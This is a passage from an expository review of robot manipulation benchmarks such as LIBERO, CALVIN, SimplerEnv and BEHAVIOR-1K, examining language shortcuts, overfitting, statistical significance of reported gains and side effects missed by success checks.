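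| Drawer action | 3 | 31.7% |

The success rate across all 59 new tasks was 21.4%. Hou and Zhao conclude that π0.5's actions depend little on language, and least on the destination given in the instruction.

Zero successes in 260 attempts could come from more than one weakness. To put a bowl on the stove instead of on the plate, π0.5 has to understand "stove" and make a movement that no demonstration in that scene contained. A robot that goes to the plate and one that goes to the stove but drops the bowl beside it both count as failures in the success rate.

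This is hard to fix with more training data. After training on 56 demonstrations of a single new task, π0.5 went from 3.75% to 90% on that task, which Hou and Zhao attribute to memorisation. When they trained it on five new tasks from the Spatial suite plus one standard task, it reached 28% on the new tasks. Adding the other 39 standard tasks lowered this to 4%. The standard tasks reward a policy for doing the usual thing in each scene, so training on many of them may teach it to ignore instructions.

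### Following the instruction to the wrong place

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem with success rates by recording where the gripper first closed. They tested six policies on five tasks from the Object suite. In one test, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object without changing the instruction. Five policies almost always went to where the requested object had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

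This could mean that the policies were following the scene or that they were following the instruction, because both point to the old place. So Zhang and colleagues ran a second test, in which the scene stayed the same and the instruction named another object in it. Imagine a scene where the task has always been to fetch the soup, and the robot now has to fetch the butter. It could go to three places:

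- the soup, if it follows the scene
- the spot where the butter stood in the butter task's own demonstrations, if it has learned to connect the word "butter" with a place
- the butter, if it connects the word with what the camera shows

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA based their movements on the current scene. π0, π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 went to the memorized location regardless of what was there. Zhang and colleagues call this an instruction shortcut. The π policies do respond to the instruction, but they use it to select a memorized movement.

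They then examined attention in π0.5 to see whether the model had located the moved object at all. When an object moved, attention from the instruction's words for it to its new position in the image increased, so π0.5 had some information about where the object was. In π0 and π0-FAST, this attention did not follow the object.

The instruction can affect π0.5's action by two routes. In one, the parts of the network that process the image read the instruction, and the action part then reads the image. In the other, the action part reads the instruction directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn, counting reaches more strictly than before to exclude places that might belong to another task's shortcut:

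| | Moved object reached, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| π0.5 unchanged | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

π0.5 made no correct reaches when the route through the image was blocked, so it was already using the image. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the number of correct reaches, so that route had been steering the arm towards the object's old position. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. The standard test does not reveal the conflict between the two routes, because the visible object is in the remembered position.

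Zhang and colleagues used this to build a correction that needs no further training. It strengthens the effect of the route through the image and removes that of the direct route. On Object tasks with moved targets, it raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. When the target was milk, the corrected policy reached the moved carton in 46 of 50 episodes, while the unchanged policy never reached it. The policy already had the skill needed to pick up the milk, so at least some of the failures come from how it uses its instructions.

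### Why the studies disagree

Some of these studies conclude that policies ignore their instructions, and Zhang and colleagues find that in some policies the instruction overrides what the camera shows. The findings are compatible, because they come from different suites, different policies and different kinds of change. It helps to work out what three imaginary policies would do in each test:

| Test | Follows the scene | Recalls a place from the instruction | Finds the named object |
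|---|---|---|---|
| Original Object suite | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Original Goal suite | Succeeds about one time in ten | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Empty instruction, Object suite | Succeeds | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| Target moved | Goes to the old place | Goes to the old place | Goes to the object |
| New request in an old scene | Goes to the usual target | Goes to where the requested object stood in training | Goes to the requested object |

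All three policies do well on the original Object suite, so it can't distinguish them. Moving the target exposes memorised positions but doesn't show whether the scene or the instruction triggered the memory. Only the new request can distinguish all three, and only if someone records where the arm went, because the first two policies would both score zero if only successes were counted.

The choice of suite explains much of the disagreement. Removing or garbling the instruction does little harm to OpenVLA-OFT on Object but a great deal on Goal, as the translations show. However, Fei and colleagues write that an empty instruction hurt the model significantly only on the long tasks. This doesn't fit the pattern, because without an instruction the model should have had no way to tell the ten Goal tasks apart.

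The policies were also trained differently. OpenVLA-OFT normally comes in separate versions, each trained on one suite. Using the instruction never helped the Object version during training. π0 and π0.5 each have a single version trained on all four suites, including Goal, where connecting words with movements did help. This may be why OpenVLA-OFT follows the scene and the π policies follow the instruction, but it can't be the full explanation. Fei and colleagues also tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites together, and its score fell 14 points when instructions were reworded, about the same as the usual version's 16.

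The claim that policies ignore language is therefore too broad. On three of LIBERO's four suites, a policy can ignore language and still score well, and some do. On the Goal suite, high-scoring policies use the instruction, but they need only remember which movement goes with which sentence. Finding a named object in an unfamiliar place is a further ability. When Zhang and colleagues swapped objects on the Object suite, only π0.5 showed much of this ability among the six policies they tested.

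### What carries over to CALVIN

None of the experiments above used CALVIN, so any judgement about it has to be based on how the benchmark works. Hou and Zhao include it among the benchmarks that do not force a policy to rely on language, but they do not test this claim, and it seems wrong for the simplest shortcut.

CALVIN resembles the Goal suite more than the other three, because one desk serves for many tasks and each chain starts with the arm in a neutral position. With all three blocks on the table, about 19 of the 34 tasks are possible: six rotations, six pushes, three lifts, one movement each for the door and the drawer, and one change to each light. An agent that couldn't read its instructions would choose the right task about one time in 19. The time limit is generous, but even if the agent could try five different tasks per instruction, and the extra changes did no harm, it would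 succeed only 26% of the time, for an ATC of about 0.36. Policies that score above 4.5 must therefore be using their instructions.

However, the policies may be using the instructions only as labels. There is about one test sentence per task, so a policy has to do little more than tell 34 requests apart. The next section describes a small model with no language encoder. A score of 4.78 is no evidence that a policy would understand "make it brighter in here" or "put the blue one where the red one was".

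CALVIN policies may also rely on remembered places, depending on the protocol. When a policy is trained and tested in scene D, the drawer handle and the light switch stay in the same places, so the policy could respond to "open the drawer" by repeating a movement to a remembered spot. In ABC→D the fixtures have moved, so a policy that did this would often miss the handle. A high ABC→D score is therefore some evidence that the policy locates the drawer before reaching. The evidence is weaker for the blocks, because the official test always starts them from the same few positions.

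## Does a high CALVIN score show general manipulation skill?

A high CALVIN score shows that a policy can reliably handle three blocks, a drawer, a sliding door and two lights on one kind of desk. It is weak evidence of general manipulation skill. A small model that cannot read its instructions scores about two thirds of the top score, and good policies do much worse when the blocks start in different places or the camera image is blurred.

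Most of this evidence comes from a June 2026 audit by Jiang and colleagues. Besides CALVIN and LIBERO, it covers RoboCasa, RoboTwin 2.0 (which uses a two-armed robot) and SimplerEnv (which recreates physical robot set-ups in simulation). Jiang and colleagues asked whether a simple model can score highly, whether policies overfit the test, whether reported gains are larger than chance would produce, and whether training data collected under conditions close to the test's can substitute for ability.

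They rejected the easier check of whether policies that rank highly on one benchmark also rank highly on others. Researchers choose which benchmarks to report and tune their policies for those, so new papers almost always claim the best score on every benchmark they include.

### A small model that cannot read

To look for shortcuts, Jiang and colleagues built a deliberately simple model, which they call a probe. It has about 90 million parameters, roughly a fiftieth as many as Xiaomi-Robotics-0, the policy with the best ABCD→D score. The probe combines DINOv2, a network pretrained on ordinary images, with a small network that turns DINOv2's output into arm movements. It has no language encoder and was not pretrained on robot data.

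The probe receives a task number instead of an instruction. It looks up the number in a table with one entry for each of the 34 CALVIN tasks and passes that entry to the movement network. The entries start as random numbers and change during training, so they contain no information from a language model about drawers or blocks.

The table compares the probe with a widely cited VLA and with the best score Jiang and colleagues found for each test. CALVIN scores are ATC, and the rest are success rates.

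| Test | Probe | Widely cited VLA | Best reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALVIN, D→D | 3.12 | 2.83 (DeeR-VLA) | 4.52 |
| CALVIN, ABC→D | 3.24 | 2.48 (RoboFlamingo) | 4.78 |
| CALVIN, ABCD→D | 3.87 | 4.09 (RoboFlamingo) | 4.80 |
| LIBERO, Spatial | 99.0% | 84.7% (OpenVLA) | 99.8% |
| LIBERO, Object | 100.0% | 88.4% (OpenVLA) | 100.0% |
| LIBERO, Goal | 98.8% | 79.2% (OpenVLA) | 99.5% |
| LIBERO, Long | 92.4% | 53.7% (OpenVLA) | 98.8% |
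| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised | 59.4% | 72.8% (X-VLA) | 96.1% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 49.6% (GR00T-N1) | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv | 0.0% | 95.8% (X-VLA) | 97.9% |

On three of LIBERO's four suites, the probe is within one percentage point of the best result. This includes the Goal suite, because a number identifies the task as well as a sentence does. (SimplerEnv's usual training data has no fixed list of instructions, so there the probe did get a text encoder.)

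The CALVIN result is weaker. If a policy had the same chance of success on every task, the probe's ATC of 3.24 would mean succeeding at about 86% of them, and the best policy's ATC of 4.78 would mean 98.5%. On that assumption, the probe fails about nine times as often as the best policy. Jiang and colleagues write in their discussion that the probe matches the best results on both LIBERO and CALVIN, but their figures support this only for LIBERO.

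The probe performs the physical tasks in CALVIN, such as picking up blocks and opening drawers, and in ABC→D it does so in a scene it has never trained in. The result shows that a policy can reach an ATC of about 3.2 without language understanding, a large model, or pretraining on robot data. It does not show what the best policies have that the probe lacks, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim that high-scoring policies are unskilled.

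As the rules allow, they also trained and tuned the probe separately for each LIBERO suite and each CALVIN protocol, saved several versions during training, and reported the one that scored best on the test itself. Using the final version instead lowers the LIBERO average from 97.6% to 95.1% and the ABC→D score from 3.24 to 3.15. Choosing a version by its test score is normally bad practice, but neither benchmark sets aside separate validation episodes, so any developer can do the same.

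Oddly, the probe did worse when it was trained and tested in scene D than when it had never seen that scene. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to training clips that leave out the arm's approach to the object, which the probe therefore never learns.

### New positions for the blocks

To check for overfitting, Jiang and colleagues reran three policies on the same 1,000 chains from CALVIN's official test, but replaced the blocks' fixed starting positions with new ones from the training range. In a separate experiment, they kept the original positions and generated 2,000 new chains with CALVIN's own software.

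| Policy | Official test (ATC) | New chains, usual positions | Same chains, new positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 4.18 | 3.14 |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 3.14 | 2.50 |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 2.30 | 1.87 |

New task chains changed the ATC by at most 0.11, which is within the range of chance, but new block positions lowered it by 0.50 to 1.03. X-VLA completed all five tasks in 70.9% of chains with the blocks in their usual positions and in 45.9% with the blocks elsewhere.

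Scores barely fell on new chains, which suggests that developers had not tuned their policies to the 1,000 official ones. The official score is therefore a good estimate of how a policy performs with the blocks in their usual places, but it is a poor estimate of how the policy performs with the blocks in other places that its training data cover. Running more chains from the official generator would not improve the second estimate.

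The new positions stay within the training range, unlike many of the changes that Fei et al. and Zhou et al. made to LIBERO. Jiang et al. describe the drop as overfitting to a narrow test.

Alternatively, the official positions may be easier. A block close to the cabinet might be hard for any policy to grasp, however its developers had tuned it. The similar size of the drops gives this explanation some support. Converted to success per task, with the same assumption as before, X-VLA fell from about 94% to 85%, GR-1 from 86% to 78% and RoboFlamingo from 76% to 69%. Each lost between seven and nine points, although X-VLA is about two years newer and its developers had more time to adapt to the test. On the other hand, X-VLA's failure rate more than doubled, while RoboFlamingo's rose by less than a third. Three policies are too few to separate the two explanations. Jiang and colleagues could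 not run many more, because a rerun requires both the trained policy and the script that produced its score, and most developers do not release both.

*CALVIN-MAX* (2026) makes each change to the scene twice, once before the arm starts moving and once mid-movement. Comparing the two runs separates difficulty with the new arrangement from difficulty in reacting to a change mid-movement. One of its creators reviewed 400 of the changed scenes without knowing how the policy had performed, and judged none impossible and two unclear.

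In the audit, the three policies kept their order when the blocks moved. X-VLA's lead over RoboFlamingo shrank from 1.80 tasks to 1.27, about 70% of its original size. CALVIN scores can therefore identify the better policy when the gap is wide, but close rankings are less reliable. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) adds disturbances to LIBERO, such as motion blur and errors in the arm's position readings. Under normal conditions, the policy AVA-VLA scored 95% and the policy CogACT 94%, but under the disturbances AVA-VLA scored 50% and CogACT 58%.

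Jiang and colleagues also redrew LIBERO's starting positions, using the benchmark's own generator, and ran 10,000 episodes for each of three policies. No success rate changed by as much as one percentage point. This rules out tuning to particular episodes, but if the generator produces only a narrow range of episodes, running more of them doesn't broaden the test.

Samineni and Selvaraj propose measuring that narrowness by the placement radius, which is the radius of the smallest circle that contains all of an object's starting positions in a task. If the radius is one centimetre, a policy that always reaches for the centre of the circle will never be more than one centimetre off, even if it doesn't look at the object. They found a defect in LIBERO's supplied positions that makes this strategy possible, but did not establish that any trained policy uses it.

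### A stacking task with small changes

The audit contains a similar experiment on SimplerEnv, where one task is to stack a green block on a yellow one. In separate tests, Jiang and colleagues asked for the yellow block on the green one, raised the blocks by standing them on other blocks, and resampled the positions of the blocks and the arm. Each policy made 288 attempts under each condition.

| Success, % | Official task | Colours reversed | Blocks raised | New positions |
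|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 59.7 | 53.1 | 31.3 | 55.6 |
| Dexbotic | 44.8 | 47.6 | 27.4 | 38.9 |
| InternVLA-M1 | 25.3 | 16.0 | 20.8 | 16.0 |
| CogACT | 20.8 | 9.7 | 22.2 | 10.8 |

(The official scores here are lower than some published ones partly because Jiang and colleagues held every policy to the standard limit of 60 steps.)

The two weaker policies had trouble with the reversed colours and the new positions, while the two stronger ones had trouble only with the raised blocks. The remaining differences could be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the stronger policies act as if every block is on the table, because SimplerEnv's single fixed camera makes height hard to judge. A policy can do well on the official task this way, since every block there is on the table.

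The evidence that all three changes stay within the training data is weaker than it was for CALVIN's blocks. The data contain 41 demonstrations of putting green on yellow and 30 of yellow on green, so reversing the colours is about as familiar as the official task. For the raised blocks, the evidence is a count of words such as "tower" in the instructions. This shows that stacks occur in the data, but not that the robot often picks up a block from the top of one.

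### Blurred and noisy images

In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the images in CALVIN, whereas moving a block also changes the physical task. They applied 18 kinds of corruption, each at the three highest of five standard severity levels. They compared VLA-Adapter, a strong small policy, with their own version of it, also called StableVLA, which adds a component meant to filter out visual noise. Neither policy had trained in the test scene or on corrupted images.

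| ATC | VLA-Adapter, level 3 | VLA-Adapter, level 5 | StableVLA, level 3 | StableVLA, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger or weaker colours | 4.13 | 4.14 | 4.20 | 4.17 |
| Brightness | 4.16 | 3.74 | 4.04 | 2.71 |
| Frost on the lens | 3.61 | 3.37 | 3.11 | 2.64 |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 2.35 | 0.29 | 2.02 | 0.60 |
| JPEG compression | 1.80 | 0.53 | 2.79 | 1.50 |
| Motion blur | 0.69 | 0.01 | 1.23 | 0.24 |
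| Average of all 18 | 2.56 | 1.44 | 2.77 | 1.51 |

With clean images, VLA-Adapter scored 4.14 and StableVLA 4.17. The average scores under corruption hide large differences between corruption types. Changing the colours had no effect, perhaps because the training images already included mild random colour changes. Motion blur at level 3 made VLA-Adapter fail most first tasks. The drops at level 3 are more informative than those at level 5, where some images may no longer contain the detail any policy would need.

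JPEG compression, the usual way to shrink image files, cut VLA-Adapter's CALVIN score by more than half even at level 3. On LIBERO's Spatial and Object suites, a policy of the same design succeeded at least 98% of the time at every compression level. A policy design that tolerates compressed images on one benchmark may therefore fail with them on another.

StableVLA's advantage is also uneven. It did better than VLA-Adapter with blur and compression but worse with frost, snow and brightness, and at level 5 its average lead was only 0.07. Fu and colleagues claim that their policy consistently completes more tasks, which is true of the averages at each level but not of every type of corruption.

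A steady score when images are corrupted is not necessarily a good sign. A failed variant of StableVLA completed 0.46 tasks per chain with clean images and between 0.44 and 0.48 with almost every corruption, including heavy blur. Most likely, it hardly used the images and completed a few tasks with movements that happened to work.

Similar problems occurred outside the simulator. When Fu and colleagues put a plastic cover over the camera of a physical robot, VLA-Adapter's success at picking up and placing objects fell from eight in ten attempts to two in ten.

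### How large does a gain have to be?

New papers usually present a higher average as progress, even when the gain is small. Suppose that a policy succeeds in 95% of 500 episodes, the size of one LIBERO suite. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 500) ≈ 0.01

or about one percentage point. If another policy has a similar score from separate episodes, the standard error of the difference is about √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 points. Jiang and colleagues use a one-sided test at the 5% level, meaning that a policy that is really no better would pass at most about one time in 20. Passing requires a difference of 1.645 standard errors, so the two policies must be about 2.3 points apart. The stricter two-sided test requires about 2.7 points.

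A smaller gain can be convincing if both policies attempt the same episodes, because then only the episodes where their results differ matter. Call the number that only the new policy completes b, and the number that only the old policy completes c. The test statistic is approximately

Z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and the gain is significant if Z is greater than 1.645. Suppose that the old policy completes 475 of 500 episodes and the new one completes 483. The new policy might complete everything the old one did plus eight more episodes, so that b = 8, c = 0 and Z ≈ 2.8. Or the two policies might never fail the same episode, so that b = 25, c = 17 and Z ≈ 1.2. The averages are 95.0% and 96.6% in both cases, but only the first gain is significant.

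Most papers publish only the average, so Jiang and colleagues used averages alone to calculate, for each comparison, the smallest gain that could be significant and the smallest that would be significant whatever the individual results were. By their formulas, if the previous best on a LIBERO suite is 95%, a gain of one or two episodes is never significant, a gain of 11 or more (2.2 points) always is, and anything in between is inconclusive. If the previous best is 99%, only a perfect score would be a provable improvement.

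Only 19.8% of the best-score claims on LIBERO are provably significant by this method, compared with 19.7% on SimplerEnv, 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. The other LIBERO claims may include real improvements that the published averages cannot confirm. Jiang and colleagues point out that the differences between benchmarks come partly from their popularity. Fewer teams have reported results on RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0, so successive records are further apart. Jiang and colleagues compared each policy with the previous best listed in its own paper. Using the highest earlier score from any paper would presumably make the shares smaller.

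Models now score so high on LIBERO that further gains are hard to prove. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) lists six current models with averages between 96.5% and 98.1%. Two of them, FastWAM and OpenPI, differ by 0.03 percentage points, which is less than one episode in 2,000.

The same problem affects CALVIN. *CounterAlign* reports that its method raised the ABC→D score from 3.93 to 4.03. At scores near 4, the number of completed tasks typically varies by about 1.7 from chain to chain. With 1,000 separate chains for each policy, a gain would therefore have to be about 0.13 to pass the one-sided test, and the reported gain is only 0.10. The method also did slightly better at all five chain lengths, but this adds little evidence because the five rates count many of the same chains.

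These calculations don't account for the luck involved in training each policy. Fu and colleagues tested VLA-Adapter at five stages of a training run and got CALVIN scores of 3.60, 4.14, 3.63, 3.92 and 4.10. They used the highest as their baseline, which was fair to VLA-Adapter. The spread of 0.54 is more than five times the gain reported in *CounterAlign*, so a developer could appear to make considerable progress just by choosing the version with the best test score.

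The computer used to run a benchmark can also affect the result. Jiang and colleagues ran one LIBERO episode twice with the same policy, changing only the type of processor. A tiny difference in the simulator's calculations appeared at the first step, affected the camera image at step 54 and the arm's actions at step 58, and had changed the recorded outcome by step 88. On CALVIN, a different processor changed none of 50 chains, but a different graphics card changed the policy's actions from the start. A slightly different score on a rerun is therefore not evidence that the original was wrong.

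Many robotics experiments run too few trials to compare policies reliably. According to *Physical AI* (2026), an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 trials per policy. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) quotes a warning from a team at the Toyota Research Institute that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

CALVIN's evaluation is large enough to support success rates for individual tasks as well as its usual average score. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 episodes per task before drawing conclusions about a single task. A policy with an ATC of 4.78 attempts about 4,850 tasks in 1,000 chains, an average of more than 140 attempts at each of the 34 tasks. Developers could publish the success rate for each task without further testing, which would reveal weaknesses hidden by the average.

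### Training beside the test

Policies tested on SimplerEnv are usually trained on recordings of a physical robot, but the rules do not limit what data a developer may use. A high score is therefore not necessarily evidence that a policy can generalise from those recordings to the simulator. Jiang and colleagues showed how much the choice of training data matters.

Researchers trained four small policies, each with 22 million parameters, on one task each. Every task has 24 official starting arrangements. For each arrangement, a script produced five demonstrations in the same simulator, with the objects moved by up to 2.5 millimetres and turned by up to 15 degrees. Together, the policies succeeded in 91 of 96 test episodes. The previously reported result for X-VLA, which has 0.9 billion parameters and broad pretraining, was 92 of 96.

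Jiang and colleagues adjusted the script until it produced a high-scoring policy, so 91 of 96 is not a typical result for this kind of training. It shows only that a policy can reach that score after training on episodes almost identical to the test episodes. X-VLA may have reached its score by generalising, but we cannot tell from the score alone.

The experiment also shows that a low score for one simple model does not rule out every shortcut in a benchmark. The probe, which has a similar design, had earlier scored 0% on SimplerEnv after training on the recordings of the physical robot, and Jiang and colleagues took this as a sign that there was no shortcut of that kind. Training data collected close to the test conditions then provided a different shortcut.

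Jiang and colleagues did not apply this check to CALVIN because its training data already cover the test or come close to it. How close they come depends on the protocol. When the probe's training data included scene D as well as the other three, its score rose from 3.24 to 3.87, although part of the gain could come from having more data overall.

### Proposals for better protocols

Jiang and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks vary their objects and scenes much more widely, so that a policy adapted to one arrangement is less likely to score well. They cite RoboTwin 2.0, where the probe trails the best policy by more than 35 points. However, the probe scored 59.4% with random backgrounds, lighting, table heights and clutter, and 60.4% without them, so these variations were evidently not what limited its score. The two-armed tasks may be harder to learn.

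RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboCasa did better in the audit than CALVIN, LIBERO and SimplerEnv, but they were subject to fewer of its checks. Jiang and colleagues report no overfitting experiments for either benchmark, and the check on training data did not apply to them.

They also propose that a benchmark specify how large a gain must be to count as an improvement, and that it include enough episodes to detect gains of the size researchers want to claim. If the episodes are fixed, developers should publish the result of each one so that anyone can calculate b and c. If developers can choose their training data, the benchmark should either restrict that data or require developers to state how close it is to the test.

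Jiang and colleagues consider all five benchmarks useful for everyday work, such as finding bugs or comparing a policy with its earlier versions, but they object to treating a new record as progress for the field. They suggest that authors use the audit to argue for reporting results on a stronger benchmark instead, and that reviewers use it to question small gains.

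## What does the success check leave out?

ALFRED and CALVIN check whether the requested change took place and almost nothing else about what the agent did. An agent can leave a kitchen messy or scatter the blocks on the desk and still get a full score.

### What an agent can get away with

An ALFRED agent whose task is to heat a potato slice and put it on the counter can pass even if it opens every cupboard in the kitchen while looking for a knife and closes none of them. All four goal conditions that Shridhar and colleagues set for this task concern the potato, so the agent would also pass if it sliced the bread, the lettuce and every apple in the room.

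The written instructions sometimes require more than the success check does. One worker's instructions for storing two pencils end with closing the cabinet. But none of the five parameters that define a task describes a door, so an agent that left the cabinet open should still succeed.

ALFRED's path-weighted score even penalizes tidiness, because extra actions lower it. If the demonstration has 50 actions and an agent completes the task in 100 but leaves open eight cupboards it opened, it scores 50/100 = 0.50. Closing them would take eight more actions and reduce the score to 50/108, or about 0.46.

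When told to open the drawer, a CALVIN arm may knock a block aside as it reaches for the handle. Mees and colleagues require only that the drawer has moved at least 10 cm, so the arm passes even if the block falls off the desk. Their criteria also don't limit how hard the arm may pull. For the unstacking task, they explicitly accept pushing the top block off, and one of their example instructions is "collapse the stacked blocks". This doesn't harm plain blocks, but a robot that learned to unstack plates this way could break them.

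Some bad behavior does lower the score. An ALFRED agent that keeps walking into furniture will reach the limit on failed actions. In CALVIN, a block on the floor ends the chain if a later instruction requires that block, but otherwise doesn't affect the score.

Designers can add some of the missing conditions to the goal. In *Habitat 2.0* (2021), where a robot rearranges objects in a simulated home, the goals for tidying the house and setting the table require the fridge and drawer to be closed. But such a list covers only the side effects its writer thought of. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) has a broader rule. Its robot takes measurements at a laboratory bench, and a run succeeds only if the robot also undoes every change the objective didn't call for. A robot that gets the right reading but doesn't restore the bench reaches the fifth of six milestones and fails the task.

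If the simulator doesn't model breakage, even a complete check of the final state would miss that the robot dropped a plate and picked it up again. To catch the drop, the scoring has to include what happened during the episode. Researchers have tried this on a larger household benchmark, BEHAVIOR-1K.

### BEHAVIOR-1K

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) began *BEHAVIOR-1K* by asking people what they wanted robots to do. They collected about 2,000 activities from time-use surveys and how-to articles, and 1,461 people in the United States rated them. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor ranked highest, and playing games ranked near the bottom. The benchmark consists of 909 of the highest-rated activities and 91 from an earlier version.

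BEHAVIOR-1K's activities take place in 50 simulated houses, gardens, offices and other places, with more than 9,000 object models. Its simulator, OmniGibson, models liquids and cloth as well as solid objects. Ordinary people wrote the goals as logical conditions, such as a jar being inside a cabinet and the cabinet being closed. The robot has to satisfy them by moving around and handling the objects itself, so the benchmark combines ALFRED's household chores with the physical control that CALVIN requires.

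The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition, used 50 of the activities. The organisers ranked entries by Q-score, the share of goal conditions that the robot satisfied, averaged over all attempts. According to the *Challenge Leaderboard* (BEHAVIOR Challenge, 2025), the winning team, Robot Learning Collective (RLC), scored 0.26 on the held-out test and completed 12.4% of its attempts in full. The runner-up, Comet, scored 0.25 and completed 11.4%.

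The 2026 challenge doubled the number of tasks but still ranked entries by goal conditions with partial credit (BEHAVIOR Challenge, 2026). Tasks with the same Q-score can have quite different completion rates. In the task records in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), cooking a frozen pie and tidying a bathroom both have a Q-score of 0.70, but the robot completed the pie in seven of ten attempts and the bathroom in two. The bathroom score includes partial credit for attempts the robot did not finish.

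### Scoring the same robots for safety

Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* that scores based on final states hide unsafe behaviour and can exaggerate performance. They tested this on two vision-language-action models, RLC and Comet.

Eight robotics experts watched 500 recordings of RLC, ten attempts at each of the 50 tasks, and noted why it failed. Failed grasps occurred in more tasks than any other error. Often the robot needed to move the object before it could pick it up, for example by sliding a book to the edge of a table. It also frequently hit things it wasn't handling, such as furniture, although most of the scenes were uncluttered. In a few cases it mixed up two tasks and put a chicken on the shoe rack or a shoe in the fridge.

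Rasouli and colleagues then reran both policies on 20 tasks of moderate difficulty that involve objects besides the ones to be moved. They calculated the usual score and two new ones. For a task with N goal conditions, the usual score is

Q = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

where gᵢ is 1 if the robot satisfied condition i and 0 otherwise. The safety Q-score (sQ) gives credit for a condition only if the robot also treated the object properly:

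sQ = (g₁p₁h₁ + g₂p₂h₂ + … + g_Np_Nh_N) / N

Here pᵢ is 0 if an object that should stand upright, such as a kettle, has tilted by more than 30 degrees, and hᵢ is 0 if the robot dropped or mishandled something that needs care, such as a plate, a toaster or an open container of food. Suppose the robot has to put three appliances in a cabinet and close it. It puts all three inside but drops the mixer on the way and leaves the cabinet open. Its Q is 3/4 = 0.75 and its sQ is 2/4 = 0.50.

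The safety-enhanced Q-score (seQ) also covers M supporting objects, such as a chopping board or a table. Each has a value sⱼ, which is 0 if the robot knocked the object over, caused another hazard with it, or moved it more than 10 cm:

seQ = (g₁p₁h₁ + … + g_Np_Nh_N + s₁ + … + s_M) / (N + M)

If a robot packing a lunchbox satisfies four of six conditions and leaves the box in place but drops the chopping board, its seQ is (4 + 1)/(6 + 2), or about 0.63. Touching an object isn't in itself a violation, because a robot may have to lean on a mattress or push a cup aside to do its job.

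| Average over 20 tasks | RLC | Comet |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.256 | 0.192 |
| sQ | 0.239 | 0.173 |
| seQ if the robot had disturbed no supporting objects | 0.395 | 0.338 |
| seQ | 0.356 | 0.304 |
| Violations per attempt, objects to be moved | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Violations per attempt, supporting objects | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The robots committed nearly one violation per attempt, and the official score does not count any of them as violations. This is good evidence that final-state scoring hides unsafe behaviour. The evidence that it exaggerates performance is weaker, because replacing Q with sQ lowered the average by less than 0.02 for both policies and did not change their order. RLC's score fell on seven of the 20 tasks and Comet's on six. The largest drop was Comet's, from 0.20 to 0.05 on rearranging the kitchen.

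The average drop is small partly because these policies fail so often. A robot that drops a plate and never puts it away has already lost the credit for that plate, so sQ has nothing further to deduct. Rasouli and colleagues point out that a robot unable to grasp anything also has little opportunity to do damage. A policy that finished most of its tasks would have more credit to lose but might also drop fewer things, so these results don't show how large its deduction would be.

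The seQ figures are harder to interpret than the violation counts because a robot earns credit for each supporting object it leaves alone. RLC satisfied none of the conditions for cooking cabbage but still had an seQ of 0.389 on that task. A robot that never moved would have scored 0.556, so RLC made the kitchen worse. Because of the credit for untouched objects, an seQ of 0.356 isn't evidence of better performance than a Q of 0.256.

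Even these counts are incomplete, because Rasouli and colleagues tracked only the objects involved in each task. A robot handling the cabbage could knock over an unrelated lamp and lose no points. They also report that violations were rare in the human demonstrations, so training a policy on careful demonstrations does not ensure that it will avoid violations.

### Grasping and varied objects

Besides the agent's conduct, the tests leave out several demands of real housework. ALFRED's simulator completes every grasp for the agent, and CALVIN's arm has to grasp only three plain blocks. Mees and colleagues wrote that they would add more realistic objects to CALVIN if progress in the field made it necessary.

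BEHAVIOR-1K tests both grasping and variety, with objects from more than 1,900 categories. The experts found that grasping was the most widespread problem, which suggests that ALFRED removes one of the hardest parts of a chore. But the low BEHAVIOR scores can't be attributed to grasping or unfamiliar objects alone, because the tasks are also much longer than CALVIN's and the robot must coordinate two arms and navigate a house.

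### Unclear instructions

An ALFRED agent can't ask a question, since none of its 13 actions produces speech. It rarely needs to, because the success check accepts any object of the right type. If a kitchen has two mugs and the instruction is to rinse "the mug", rinsing either one passes, though a person who asked for their own mug would want that one.

TEACh, which uses the same simulator as ALFRED, is based on about 3,000 conversations between two people. The commander knew the task and where things were, and the follower carried out the task and could ask for help. The Embodied AI Workshop's *Generalist Language Grounding Agents Challenge* (2023) invited teams to enter one agent in both benchmarks. The only entry listed, ECLAIR from Yonsei University, succeeded in 50.4% of ALFRED's episodes in unseen rooms but only 13.2% of TEACh's.

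Besides dialogue, differences between the two tests in the agent's height, its actions and the layout of the rooms could also explain this gap. The challenge also used a version of TEACh in which the agent works from a finished conversation. The agent has to find the task in the questions, answers and corrections, but it never has to notice that an instruction is unclear and decide to ask. A good score on this version would therefore show that an agent can understand clarification, but not whether it would ask for it.

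### Impossible and dangerous instructions

Every task in ALFRED and CALVIN is meant to be feasible, so an agent should always attempt the instruction. An agent that declined a task would score zero, the same as one that tried and failed, so neither benchmark gives developers a reason to build an agent that can refuse.

The LIBERO policy that reached for the missing salad dressing shows what can happen when an instruction is impossible. A policy that outputs only arm movements cannot report that the bottle is missing. The most it could do is stay still, which was never rewarded in training.

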